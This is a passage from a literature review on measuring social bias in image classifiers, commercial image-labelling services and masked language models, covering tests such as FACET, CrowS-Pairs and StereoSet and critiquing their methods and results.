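All of these tests require a researcher to decide in advance which attribute to examine. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, tried to find the attribute automatically. Their method uses a generative model, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image. Moving $z$ steadily in one direction changes the image gradually, for example from a young face to an old one. The method searches for the direction $w$ that most affects the output of the classifier under test, by minimising

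$$\mathcal{L}_V = -\log \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \big| P(\hat{t} \mid I_{i+1}) - P(\hat{t} \mid I_i) \big|$$

where $I_1, \dots, I_N$ are images generated at successive steps along $w$, and $P(\hat{t} \mid I)$ is the classifier's prediction for an image. The loss is low when the prediction changes a lot from one image to the next.

Used alone, this could find something trivial, because a gender classifier's prediction naturally changes as a face changes from male to female. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty that pushes $w$ to be perpendicular to the direction for the classifier's target and to any other directions the researcher already knows about. People then look at the generated series and name what changes.

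The search found that gender classifiers responded to head pose. After Li and Xu excluded pose, age, glasses and smiling, it found that they also responded to lighting and baldness. A cat classifier responded to fur shade, a tower classifier to whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower, and a bedroom classifier to the number of beds, which few researchers would have thought to test.

The search is unreliable. Li and Xu compared the directions it found with reference directions for known attributes. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.23 and 0.17 on two simple test datasets and 0.06 and 0.17 on two sets of faces. These results mostly beat the alternatives they tried, but a direction that matches so poorly probably changes several attributes at once. For example, if the generator has learned that bald people are usually men, making a face balder may also make it more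 masculine in other ways, and the gender classifier may be responding to those other changes.

#### Comparing where a model looks

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, approach the problem through heat maps that show which parts of an image most affect a label. If the map for "wearing lipstick" closely resembles the map for "male", the model may be using gender to decide about the lipstick. They scale each map $M$ to sum to one, written $\hat{M}$, and compare two maps over all pixels:

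$$\text{Attention-IoU}(M_1, M_2) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (\hat{M}_1)_{ij} (\hat{M}_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \left( \frac{(\hat{M}_1)_{ij} + (\hat{M}_2)_{ij}}{2} \right)^2}$$

The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. They first checked the score on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As they made the background more predictive of bird type in the training data, the overlap between the model's map and the actual bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 81% to 21%.

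On CelebA, "wearing lipstick" had a score of 0.94 with "male", the highest of any attribute. To detect lipstick, the model used the eyes, nose and hair as well as the mouth, in much the same pattern as for gender. Although lipstick is visible, the label seems to depend on whether the face looks like a woman's.

A high score can also be misleading, because two attributes can depend on different features in the same part of the image. "Eyeglasses" scored 0.86 with "male", but when Serianni and colleagues trained a gender classifier only on people wearing glasses, it relied mainly on the mouth. The two labels therefore apparently depended on different features around the eyes.

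Their comparison of blond and wavy hair is more useful for correcting a dataset. Both labels had a similar correlation with gender in the predictions. When they changed the mix of training images to weaken that correlation, the score for wavy hair also fell, but the score for blond hair hardly changed. They suspect some unlabelled feature connects blond hair and gender. If so, balancing the labels would not remove the connection, much as showing the 2018 captioner equal numbers of men and women did not reduce its errors.

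#### An agent that proposes and tests explanations

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., October 2025) uses a language-model agent, SAIA, to search for features that a vision model may depend on. SAIA, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes a feature, generates or edits images to test it, and records the vision model's scores. It then writes a conclusion and checks it on two new sets of images, one with the feature and one without. If the scores for the two sets do not differ as expected, it starts another round. Most searches ended after two to four rounds.

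To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 detectors with 18 kinds of known faults. One apron detector, which followed the stereotype, gave its full score only when a woman wore the apron. Another reversed it, giving its full score only when a man did. The agent's descriptions predicted the behaviour of the stereotyped detectors better than that of the reversed ones. Li and colleagues say this is probably because the language model's own biases affect which explanations it considers. Such a search may therefore be better at confirming familiar stereotypes than at finding unfamiliar ones.

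The agent also tends to stop too soon. In a small extra test, it found both faults in 80% of detectors that needed two features together, but in only 20% of detectors where either feature was enough.

In models in real use, SAIA found that CLIP scores "teacher" higher when the background is a classroom and "scientist" higher when it is a traditional laboratory, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, depends on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These findings show that a label for a person's role can depend heavily on the setting, which often differs by gender in the training photographs, although none of them is itself a stereotype about a social group.

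### Stereotyped labels and unequal detection rates

A detector has to find a person before it can attach a stereotyped word to them, and it may find people from some groups less reliably. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test set for both problems. Trained annotators drew boxes around 50,000 people in 32,000 images and labelled each person's perceived gender, age group and skin tone, along with one of 52 roles such as nurse or guitarist.

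For detection, they tested a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, reaches a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector found 98.4% of people with the lightest skin tone and 96.5% of those with the darkest. At a stricter threshold of 0.75, it found 85.0% and 80.4%. The bottom-up attention detector is also a Faster R-CNN but was trained on different data, so its gaps between skin tones may differ.

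The first gap means that the detector missed 3.5% of the darkest-skinned people, about twice the 1.6% it missed among the lightest-skinned. The larger gap at the strict threshold comes mostly from differences in how accurately it drew the boxes. The gap also varied with hair type. It was about ten points at the strict threshold for bald people, while for people with straight hair the detector did slightly better on darker skin.

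To test labels, Gustafson and colleagues used CLIP to classify the role of people who appeared alone in an image, and compared its accuracy for each perceived gender. CLIP recognised nurses 12.9 percentage points more often when they looked like women, and labourers 10.3 points more often when they looked like men. These gaps are much closer to stereotypes than missed detections are. But not every large gap fits a familiar stereotype (CLIP was also 17 points better at recognising retailers who looked like women), and the photographs were not matched for setting. If the female nurses were more often in hospital corridors than the male nurses, CLIP's reliance on backgrounds could account for some of the difference.

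The result for person detection seems to conflict with the later check by Girrbach and colleagues, who found no systematic difference between demographic groups for YOLO11. They used FACET as one of their two test sets, so different photographs cannot be the whole explanation. YOLO11 is a newer model and may have smaller gaps. They also set it up to find as many people as possible by keeping every box with a confidence of at least 0.25, and a gap in how precisely a detector draws its boxes matters little for that purpose. Even the older Faster R-CNN found more than 96% of the people in every skin-tone group when loosely drawn boxes counted.

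A finding of "no systematic difference" also does not rule out small gaps, or gaps in particular combinations such as dark skin and baldness. In a separate manual check, YOLO11 missed at least one person in 7.5% of 200 images, but that sample is too small to compare groups reliably.

Both findings can therefore be true. In an augmentation pipeline, failing to detect a person usually leaves out a detail, while a stereotyped label adds a false detail that a language model may then elaborate on.

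## Audits of commercial image-labelling services

A developer who needs labels for many images can buy them instead of training a detector. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller companies run services that take an image and return a list of words, usually with a confidence score for each. The companies keep their models and training data private, so outside researchers can only submit images and study the labels. Much of this research dates from 2018 to 2021 and describes the services as they were then. More recently, researchers have tested multimodal models, which can also label images.

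### Multimodal models as labellers

*Strike a POSE* (2026) used Google's Gemini to describe people in computer-generated pictures of various occupations. Gemini answered closed questions, such as what the person was holding, and was told not to mention gender, race or age. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 then answered the same questions about 800 of the pictures. On every main measure, both models' answers differed between women and men in the same direction, although Claude's answers differed more on what people were doing.

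The differences could come from the pictures, the models describing them, or both. One check compared the answers about held objects with a second method, which used an object detector and the position of the person's wrist. The two methods agreed on 80.7% of images, but only moderately after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.49). Their rankings of occupations by gender gap also agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.51). So the direction of a gap seems fairly reliable, but its size depends on the labelling method.

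*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) tests stereotyped labels more directly. Five models were shown an image of a person and had to choose one of 32 labels, including "homemaker", "business owner" and "criminal". The prompt told them to choose "despite the limited context", and their choices sometimes differed with the person's perceived gender. A forced choice shows which label a model chooses when the image contains little evidence, but not how often it would call someone a criminal if it could decline to answer. The five included small downloadable models, such as a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which may behave differently from commercial ones.

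### Portraits of the US Congress

A better comparison needs photographs of men and women who do the same job in the same setting. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) used the official portraits of the members of the 115th US Congress. Everyone in them wears business clothes and looks at the camera, usually in front of a plain background. The researchers mainly tested Google Cloud Vision and repeated the test on Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Computer Vision.

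Google's labels were mostly correct. The researchers paid people to check labels on 9,250 images that the legislators had posted on Twitter, and these people generally agreed with the labels in which Google's service had high confidence. But a service returns only a few of the many words that fit an image, and it can choose different ones for men and women. The researchers therefore called a label $\ell$ unbiased only if, for images with the same content $x$,

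$$P(\ell \mid x, \text{woman}) = P(\ell \mid x, \text{man})$$

For example, if equal shares of men and women are wearing suits, equal shares should get the label "suit".

The service's labels for the portraits failed this test. After adjusting for race, age and party, the researchers estimated that a woman's portrait received 5.3 labels about her body and physical traits, compared with 1.8 for a man's. For occupations, the estimates were 3.0 for women and 4.7 for men. Men also received more labels about clothing, so women did not receive more labels for every aspect of appearance. The count for physical traits may also exaggerate the difference, because the service can label the same hair "hairstyle", "black hair" and "long hair".

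Single labels avoid that problem. More than half of the women were labelled "hairstyle" and almost none of the men, although women were only about 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair. The researchers counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling. Google's service applied "smile" to over 90% of the women but under 25% of the men, so its main error was failing to label smiling men. The researchers warn that people often disagree about what counts as a smile, and they advise against using the label at all.

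Google's service gave only one occupation label, "television presenter", more often to women than to men. It more often labelled men "white collar worker", "spokesperson" and "military officer". Amazon's service labelled some women "girl", "teen" or "kid", although nobody in the portraits was younger than 34. Microsoft's service labelled some portraits of women "kitchen" and "cake" when they contained neither.

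Correct but selective labels can mislead as well. About 5% of the images tweeted by congresswomen had the label "girl", compared with 1.5% of those tweeted by congressmen. Some of these images probably just showed the legislators, since Google's service had also labelled adult women "girl" in the portraits. A researcher unaware of this might conclude that the women posted more pictures of children.

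The portraits of congressmen and congresswomen differ in hair and dress. No congressman had long hair and no congresswoman wore a necktie, and hair or makeup could have contributed to the label "television presenter". Google's service also recognised women as people less often than it did men, which is consistent with the unequal detection rates in other models.

### The same faces on different backgrounds

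Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) had tighter control in *To "See" is to Stereotype* because they used the same people throughout. They took 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, all showing people in the same grey T-shirt with a neutral expression, and pasted each person onto eight backgrounds. Fifty crowd workers rated each background from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). In December 2019, the researchers sent the images to services from Amazon, Clarifai, Imagga, IBM and Microsoft.

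A person counted as labelled a woman if the tags included more feminine than masculine words, and as labelled a man if they included more masculine than feminine words. Everyone else counted as neutral. The photographs show 307 women and 290 men.

| Background (median rating) | Clarifai: women / men | Amazon: women / men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128 / 359 | 329 / 67 |
| Wedding dress shop (0) | 370 / 115 | 9 / 46 |
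| Baby nursery (4) | 217 / 325 | 40 / 148 |
| Home kitchen (4) | 191 / 334 | 18 / 73 |
| Kindergarten classroom (5) | 164 / 412 | 0 / 21 |
| University classroom (5) | 173 / 283 | 126 / 348 |
| Professional kitchen (7) | 57 / 342 | 5 / 177 |
| Sports bar (7) | 250 / 307 | 31 / 43 |
| Mechanic's garage (9) | 17 / 404 | 0 / 208 |

The published accuracy scores allow an estimate of how many of the women Clarifai labelled correctly. The score is

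$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{L + W}$$

where $TP$ is the number of women labelled as women, $L$ is the number of people labelled as women and $W$ is the true number of women. For the dress shop, $F_1$ was 0.88, which gives $TP \approx 0.88 \times (370+307)/2 \approx 298$. Clarifai therefore labelled about 97% of the women correctly in the dress shop, 42% with no background and only 5% in the garage. In the dress shop it also labelled about 70 men as women. Since the faces were identical, the background must have caused the change.

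The gender stereotype of the background may not explain all of this. The same calculation gives about 80% for the sports bar, nearly twice the figure for no background, although the crowd workers rated the bar as masculine. Each setting was also a single picture, so its colours or lighting could have mattered. Testing several pictures of each setting would help to separate these explanations.

Amazon's results are harder to interpret. Its gender tags became much rarer in most settings, but its model's confidence when classifying gender may not have fallen. A service returns a limited number of tags, so tags for the scene can displace tags for the person.

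Barlas and colleagues also found that abstract words, such as those for traits and occupations, made up a larger share of Clarifai's tags for women than for men in the dress shop (21.6% compared with 18.0%). They relate this to a human tendency to make more inferences about people who fit expectations. But adding the dress shop did not raise women's share of abstract words significantly more than men's, so much of the difference may have been there without it.

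### A thermometer labelled "gun"

In April 2020, the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch tested Google's image-labelling service by editing the skin colour in an image. The service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", but the label became "tool" when AlgorithmWatch put a light overlay on the hand (*Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*).

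Google apologised and said, in a statement quoted by Kayser-Bril (2020) in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, that it had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones". It reported no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone and said it had adjusted the confidence scores for firearms.

Both accounts could be accurate. The overlay test shows that lightening the hand changed the label in this image, but one image cannot show how often skin colour matters. Google's finding that the mistake also occurred with lighter skin does not rule out a higher error rate with darker skin. Settling the question would require comparing the two rates across many matched photographs.

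The correction may not have removed the effect either. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that Google's service now gives the label "gun" only when the confidence score is high. Suppose the dark-skinned hand had scored 0.6 for "gun" and the lightened one 0.3. A threshold of 0.8 would hide both labels but leave the difference between the scores unchanged.

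The follow-up article also reports that darkening the skin of cartoon characters usually made Google's service label them as animals. It adds that Google Photos labelled Black people "gorillas" in 2015, and that Google responded by no longer returning that label, even for photos of gorillas. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) found that the problem was still unresolved.

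### What the companies changed

Google stopped returning gendered labels such as "man" and "woman" on 19 February 2020, according to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*. The company said it would use labels such as "person" instead because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". It also upgraded its general labelling model in December 2020 and released another in August 2024, so the results from the congressional portraits do not describe the current service.

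Microsoft (2022) announced that its Azure Face service would no longer infer emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair or makeup. It gave detailed reasons only for dropping emotion inference, including the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and concerns about privacy. New customers lost access at once and existing ones had until 30 June 2023, as Brandon How reported in *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*. Fortune (2022) noted that the technology would still have some uses. Azure Face is separate from Azure Computer Vision, which had put "kitchen" on women's portraits, so the changes may not have affected those labels.

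In *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues repeated a 2018 audit in August 2021 to check what had changed in practice. They used the same 597 faces, without added backgrounds. Google's service returned no gender or age tags. It had returned "person" in 2018 but no longer did so for any of the faces, and its new tags included "mammal".

Other services changed without announcing it. In 2018, Amazon's tags gave the right gender for 87% of the women and 23% of the men. By 2021, the figures were 43% and 82%. An audit can therefore go out of date without the service's users knowing. This also matters for research that uses these services. *Invisible in Search?* (2025), for example, used Amazon Rekognition's gender predictions to measure the share of women in image search results about Holocaust victims. Those predictions may be more accurate than the general tags,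 but they need to be checked separately.

Clarifai's service still used words such as "pretty" and "sexy". It gave at least one such judgement to 99% of the faces, and it gave women more of them. Although everyone had the same clothes and a neutral expression, gender accounted for about half of the variation in the share of each person's tags that were judgements.

### Causes and hidden labels

Outside auditors can measure the labels that users receive, and can edit one part of an image to show that it affects the labels, but finding out why a service produces those labels is much harder. Kayser-Bril lists several possible causes of the racist labels, including too few Black people in the training images, prejudiced annotators and developers who did not design for fairness. Any of these could produce the same output. The reversal in Amazon's gender tags is equally hard to explain from outside.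 Barlas and colleagues suggest that the company may have been trying to balance its tags, but stress that repeating an audit cannot reveal the reason for a change.

Audits also cannot show that a model has lost information when a company removes a label. A typical classifier, like the bottom-up detector, computes the scores for all its labels from one vector of image features. Deleting the output for "woman" does not change those features, so if they distinguish men from women, they can still raise the score for "hairstyle" or "nurse". Retraining without gender labels might weaken the distinction, but other labels and the surroundings would still provide clues to gender. Developers may also have good reasons to keep gender labels in their data. Google Research's *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations* describes training a general person detector while using separate gender and age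 labels to check its fairness.

Forbidding a multimodal model to use the word "woman" in a description does not stop it from recognising a woman. When *Strike a POSE* asked Claude in a separate question for the gender of people in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Claude never gave the opposite of the gender requested from the generator. For images from the unmodified generator, it called the gender of 13% of the women and 1% of the men unclear. These answers do not show whether recognising gender also influences the rest of the description.

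A test from August 2020, after Google had dropped its gender labels, suggests that image-labelling services can still label men and women differently. Wiggers (2020), in *Researchers discover evidence of gender bias in major computer vision APIs*, reports that data scientists at the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson sent pictures of people in face masks to services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The services more often mistook women's masks for duct tape or fashion accessories, and men's masks for beards or facial hair. Real stubble around a mask could explain some of the "beard" labels. Editing the same masked face to look more masculine or feminine, without adding stubble, would be a better test.

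## Tests of masked language models

Unlike the commercial labelling services, BERT and most similar models are free to download, so researchers can read the probability of every word the model could put in a blank. Choosing which probabilities to compare is harder. BERT's fillers for "The man worked as a ___" and "The woman worked as a ___" suggest a stereotype, but a word can also have a high probability simply because it is common. The main tests handle this problem differently, which affects their results.

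### Template tests

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used short template sentences. To test "programmer", they first took the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer". They then hid "programmer" as well and took the probability of "he" in "___ is a ___", which shows how likely BERT is to write "he" when it has no information about the job. The association between a target word $t$ and an attribute $a$ is the logarithm of the ratio:

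$$\text{assoc}(t,a) = \log \frac{P(t \mid a \text{ visible})}{P(t \mid a \text{ hidden})}$$

The bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". Suppose, with invented figures, that BERT gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 20% beside "programmer", and 30% and 15% when the job is hidden. Revealing the job doubles the probability of "he" and raises that of "she" by a third, so the bias score is $\log 2 - \log 1.33 \approx 0.41$. The raw ratio of 60% to 20% would give $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

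Kurita and colleagues applied this score to word lists from research on human associations. BERT linked men more with careers, mathematics and science, and women more with family and the arts, with effect sizes from 0.85 to 1.13 standard deviations. For race, they compared "white people" and "black people" with pleasant and unpleasant words and found an effect of 0.89. The effect was about the same for flowers and insects (0.87), where BERT linked flowers more with pleasant words. An older method, which compares the vectors BERT computes for words, found no significant association for any of these lists.

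They also took the job titles from the 1,000 best-paid records in a list of county employees in Maryland, and 88.5% of the titles leaned towards "he". So did 80.0% of a list of positive character traits and 78.9% of a list of negative ones. Since about four-fifths of the traits in both lists leaned male, the correction has probably not removed BERT's general lean towards "he" in this template. The result for well-paid jobs is therefore more fairly compared with about 80% than with 50%. Scores for badly paid jobs would show how much of the remaining gap is related to pay.

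Template scores also depend on the researcher's choices. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020), another template study of BERT, notes that researchers have to choose the lists of people and professions, and that the other words in the template affect the probabilities.

### CrowS-Pairs

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses sentences written by crowd workers in the United States instead of templates. Each worker wrote a sentence about a historically disadvantaged group, then copied it and changed only the words that name the group. Five more workers checked each minimal pair. Of the 2,000 pairs, 1,508 remained, in nine categories that include race, gender, religion and disability.

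One pair of this kind is "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". The test hides "ran" and records the log-probability of the true word, then does the same for "into", "old", "football" and "friend", one at a time. The sum is a pseudo-log-likelihood:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{u \in U} \log P(u \mid U_{\setminus u}, M)$$

where $M$ contains the words that differ between the two sentences, $U$ contains the words they share, and $U_{\setminus u}$ is $U$ without the hidden word. The test never hides "John" or "Shaniqua", so the sentence about John gains nothing directly from John being the commoner name. The final result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher score. Nangia and colleagues treat 50% as ideal.

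The tests covered BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa was trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, including web pages linked from Reddit. ALBERT is more compact because it uses the same parameters in several layers.

| CrowS-Pairs category | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,508 | 60.5% | 64.1% | 67.0% |
| Race | 516 | 58.1% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
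| Gender | 262 | 58.0% | 57.3% | 64.9% |
| Religion | 105 | 71.4% | 71.4% | 75.2% |
| Disability | 60 | 61.7% | 71.7% | 81.7% |

All three models tend to rate the stereotyped sentences as more likely, but many of the differences between categories are too small to interpret. With 262 pairs, chance alone can move a score by about 6 points in either direction, and with 60 pairs by about 13. Nangia and colleagues suggest that text from Reddit links may have made RoBERTa more biased than BERT. But ALBERT, which was trained on the same books and encyclopedia articles as BERT, had the highest bias score, so training text cannot be the whole explanation.

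Different patterns of bias can produce BERT's score of 60.5%, so the score is not the share of stereotypes that BERT has learned. A model would get the same score if it always chose the stereotyped sentence in 21% of the pairs and chose at random in the rest, or if it leaned slightly towards the stereotyped sentence on every topic. The score also does not measure how strongly a model prefers one sentence to the other, although Nangia and colleagues found that the models tended to favour stereotyped sentences by wider margins than the alternatives.

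The overall scores also depend on the mix of pairs. In 1,290 pairs, the sentence about the disadvantaged group expresses a stereotype. In the other 218, it violates one. For example, one such sentence is about a female CEO addressing shareholders, and the stereotyped version is about a man. RoBERTa scored the stereotyped version higher in 66.3% of the larger set but only 51.4% of the smaller one. One explanation is that RoBERTa tends to give higher scores to sentences that name a disadvantaged group, whatever they say about it. If the two kinds of pair had equal weight, the difference between RoBERTa and BERT would almost disappear, with scores of 58.9% and 59.0%.

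### StereoSet

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) keeps the group and changes the description, the reverse of CrowS-Pairs. One of its sentences is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (nonsense). The full dataset has 16,995 such triplets about gender, profession, race and religion. In half of them, the options are whole follow-up sentences instead of words.

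The nonsense option makes it possible to test language skill alongside stereotypes. The language modelling score, $lms$, is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful option above the nonsense one. The stereotype score, $ss$, is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above its opposite. Nadeem and colleagues combine them:

$$icat = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\ 100 - ss)}{50}$$

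A perfect model has an $lms$ of 100 and an $ss$ of 50, which gives an $icat$ of 100. The $icat$ is 0 for a model that always selects the stereotype and 50 for one that selects at random. The smaller version of BERT had an $lms$ of 82.5 and an $ss$ of 57.5 on the fill-in-the-blank sentences, so its $icat$ is $82.5 \times 42.5/50 \approx 70$.

| Model | $lms$ | $ss$ | $icat$ | $ss$, gender | $ss$, race |
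|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 57.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 57.0 |
| BERT-large | 82.9 | 57.6 | 70.3 | 61.2 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.9 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 72.7 | 54.4 | 66.3 | 53.6 | 54.7 |

The combined score ranks BERT above RoBERTa because RoBERTa did worse at rejecting nonsense, even though its stereotype scores are closer to 50. Its poor result on nonsense is odd, since RoBERTa outperforms BERT on most language tasks. This suggests that the method does not measure RoBERTa's probabilities well, and that RoBERTa's low stereotype score is also unreliable. When Nangia and colleagues applied their own score to StereoSet sentences, BERT and RoBERTa tied at 60.8%, and ALBERT, which Nadeem and colleagues had not tested, scored 68.2%.

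StereoSet's race results are also not comparable with those from CrowS-Pairs. Most of StereoSet's 149 "race" terms are countries or nationalities, such as "Norwegian" and "Crimean", and American crowd workers may have few stereotypes to report about them.

StereoSet comes closest to what happens when a program uses BERT to add an adjective to a caption, since the group is fixed and the model ranks the descriptions. But it doesn't correct for how common each word is. BERT might rank "soft" above "determined" for girls only because "soft" is more common in such sentences. In that case it would rank them the same way for boys, so a test for stereotypes needs to compare the two rankings.

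### Scoring sentences without hiding words

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, argue that hiding words distorts all these scores. Hiding a word removes information that the model would otherwise use, so its predictions get worse, and the context changes each time the test hides a different word. Their alternative gives the model the complete sentence and asks it to predict every word in it at once. They call this All Unmasked Likelihood, or AUL:

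$$\text{AUL}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \log P(w_i \mid S)$$

A second version, AULA, multiplies each term by $\alpha_i$, the average attention weight for word $i$. Attention weights control how much the network uses each word when it processes the others, so articles and prepositions should count less.

Predicting a visible word can be informative because BERT's training replaced some words with random ones and required BERT to predict the originals, so it had to learn to detect visible words that do not fit the context. On the CrowS-Pairs sentences, BERT recovered 82.8% of the visible words. Shuffling the word order reduced this to 69.6%, so the method depends on whether the sentence makes sense and does not just copy the input.

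Kaneko and Bollegala give an example from CrowS-Pairs: "Immigrants are only good at positions without a lot of human interaction", paired with the same sentence about Americans. BERT's CrowS-Pairs score was higher for the sentence about Americans (−31.72 against −33.84), which would mean no stereotype, but its AULA score was higher for the sentence about immigrants (−0.01 against −0.03).

Over all the pairs, the unmasked scores are mostly lower:

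| Model and category | CrowS-Pairs score | AUL | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all pairs | 58.6% | 52.9% | 54.1% |
| BERT, race | 54.3% | 52.3% | 55.2% |
| BERT, gender | 57.6% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| RoBERTa, all pairs | 65.5% | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| RoBERTa, race | 64.2% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| RoBERTa, gender | 58.4% | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| ALBERT, all pairs | 60.4% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ALBERT, race | 59.1% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
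| ALBERT, gender | 56.1% | 48.5% | 47.0% |

The CrowS-Pairs scores here differ from the original ones partly because Kaneko and Bollegala used other versions of BERT and ALBERT. The choice of score matters even more on StereoSet's gender sentences, where BERT favored the stereotype in 63.1% of cases under StereoSet's own score and in 49.8% under AUL.

Kaneko and Bollegala say that the older tests overestimated the stereotypes, but their evidence is mixed. They found that words for advantaged groups are more common in BERT's training text, and that this skews the results when the test hides every word in the sentence and predicts them all. This is a good objection to any score that includes the probability of the group's name, but the CrowS-Pairs score leaves that probability out. RoBERTa's results for the two kinds of pair were also almost the same under AUL (64.3% and 51.4%) as those Nangia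 and colleagues had found with masks (66.3% and 51.4%).

They also report that AUL and AULA agree better with people's judgements of which pairs express a stereotype. However, those judgements are about the sentences, not the model. The scores of a model that had learned no stereotypes ought not to match them, so agreement is an odd criterion for a bias score.

Their low accuracy figure for StereoSet is more informative. With the blank hidden, BERT's first choice matched one of the two crowd-written options in only 2.2% of the sentences. Many words can fit a blank and the stereotype score compares only two of them, so the low figure does not necessarily make the score unreliable, although they take it as a sign that it is. It does show that StereoSet measures a preference between two words that BERT would rarely write. A program that always inserts BERT's top word could therefore produce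 far more or far fewer stereotypes than the score suggests.

### Measuring how well a hidden word fits

Zalkikar and Chandra (2025), in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, went back to hiding words. Their test hides each word in turn, including the group's name, and measures how far the true word $w$ falls short of the model's first choice $\hat{w}$. They do this with probabilities and with ranks:

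$$\Delta P(w) = \log P(\hat{w}) - \log P(w) \qquad \text{CRR}(w) = 1 - \frac{1}{\text{rank}(w)}$$

Both are zero when the true word is the model's top prediction. A sentence's score is the average over its words, and the sentence with the lower score is the better fit. Other versions use attention weights.

One CrowS-Pairs sentence has two versions, which call either the poor or the rich ignorant about how to handle the money they have. When "money" was hidden, a small version of RoBERTa ranked it fifth among its predictions for the poor, behind words such as "problems", and fourth for the rich. The CRR values were 0.80 for the poor and 0.75 for the rich, so the word fit the rich slightly better. After further training on CrowS-Pairs sentences, "money" ranked first for the poor and second for the rich. The CRR values became 0 and 0.50, so the word now fit the poor better.

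The overall CrowS-Pairs score for an uncased version of BERT (one that ignores capital letters) depends heavily on masking. Every masked measure gave a similar score: 60.5% with the original score, 61.1% with CRR and 60.1% with $\Delta P$. AUL, which uses no masking, gave 48.3%. For RoBERTa, all the measures fell between 58% and 61%. The two models therefore appear about equally stereotyped under the masked measures, but under AUL, RoBERTa appears stereotyped and BERT very slightly anti-stereotyped.

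Zalkikar and Chandra then tested whether each measure could detect a change they had made to the models. They trained four models further, either on the CrowS-Pairs sentences that stereotype disadvantaged groups or on the matching sentences about advantaged groups. A good measure should shift in the direction of the training. With four models, nine categories and two kinds of training, there were 72 cases. CRR and $\Delta P$ shifted in the right direction in all of them, the original CrowS-Pairs score in 94%, AUL in 93% and AULA in 88%.

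This check is useful because the right answer is known, which is almost never true of a stereotype test. But it favours the new measures. The extra training taught the models to predict hidden words in these sentences, and the new measures record how well they do so. A stereotype that a model has picked up from ordinary text, in different wording, is probably harder to detect.

The choice between masked and unmasked scores should depend on how someone will use the model. Kaneko and Bollegala designed theirs with classifiers in mind, which read complete sentences. An augmentation program that fills blanks uses BERT with words hidden, so the masked scores of about 60% are the more relevant ones. (Whether any of these scores predict what a model does in later use is a separate question, as is the quality of the test sentences.)

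Most of these results are for models from 2018 to 2020. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) still chose BERT models for *Robust Debias* because the models are widely used. But the scores cannot be assumed to apply to newer encoders such as ModernBERT, since even the cased and uncased versions of BERT got different AUL scores on CrowS-Pairs, 52.9% and 48.3%.

### Dutch and Slavic languages

*Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (Strazda and Spanakis, 2025) translated the test into Dutch and adapted it, for example by changing some mentions of Mexicans to Moroccans. Strazda and Spanakis dropped 45 pairs that made little sense in Dutch or were faulty in the original, leaving 1,463. The two Dutch models, BERTje and RobBERT, both scored 54.8%. On a French version of the test, two French models scored 55.0% and 58.3%. On a revised English version, BERT scored 61.5% and RoBERTa 65.1%.

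For gender, the Dutch models were close to even, at 51.5% and 53.4%. For race, BERTje scored 51.8% and RobBERT 45.3%. RobBERT's 81.0% on disability is the highest category score for any model in the study, but it comes from only 58 pairs. The Dutch models may have learned fewer stereotypes, or they may score lower because most of the sentences began as American stereotypes that Dutch writers seldom express. Weaker language skill is another possible reason, which the study can't rule out because it has no nonsense option like StereoSet's.

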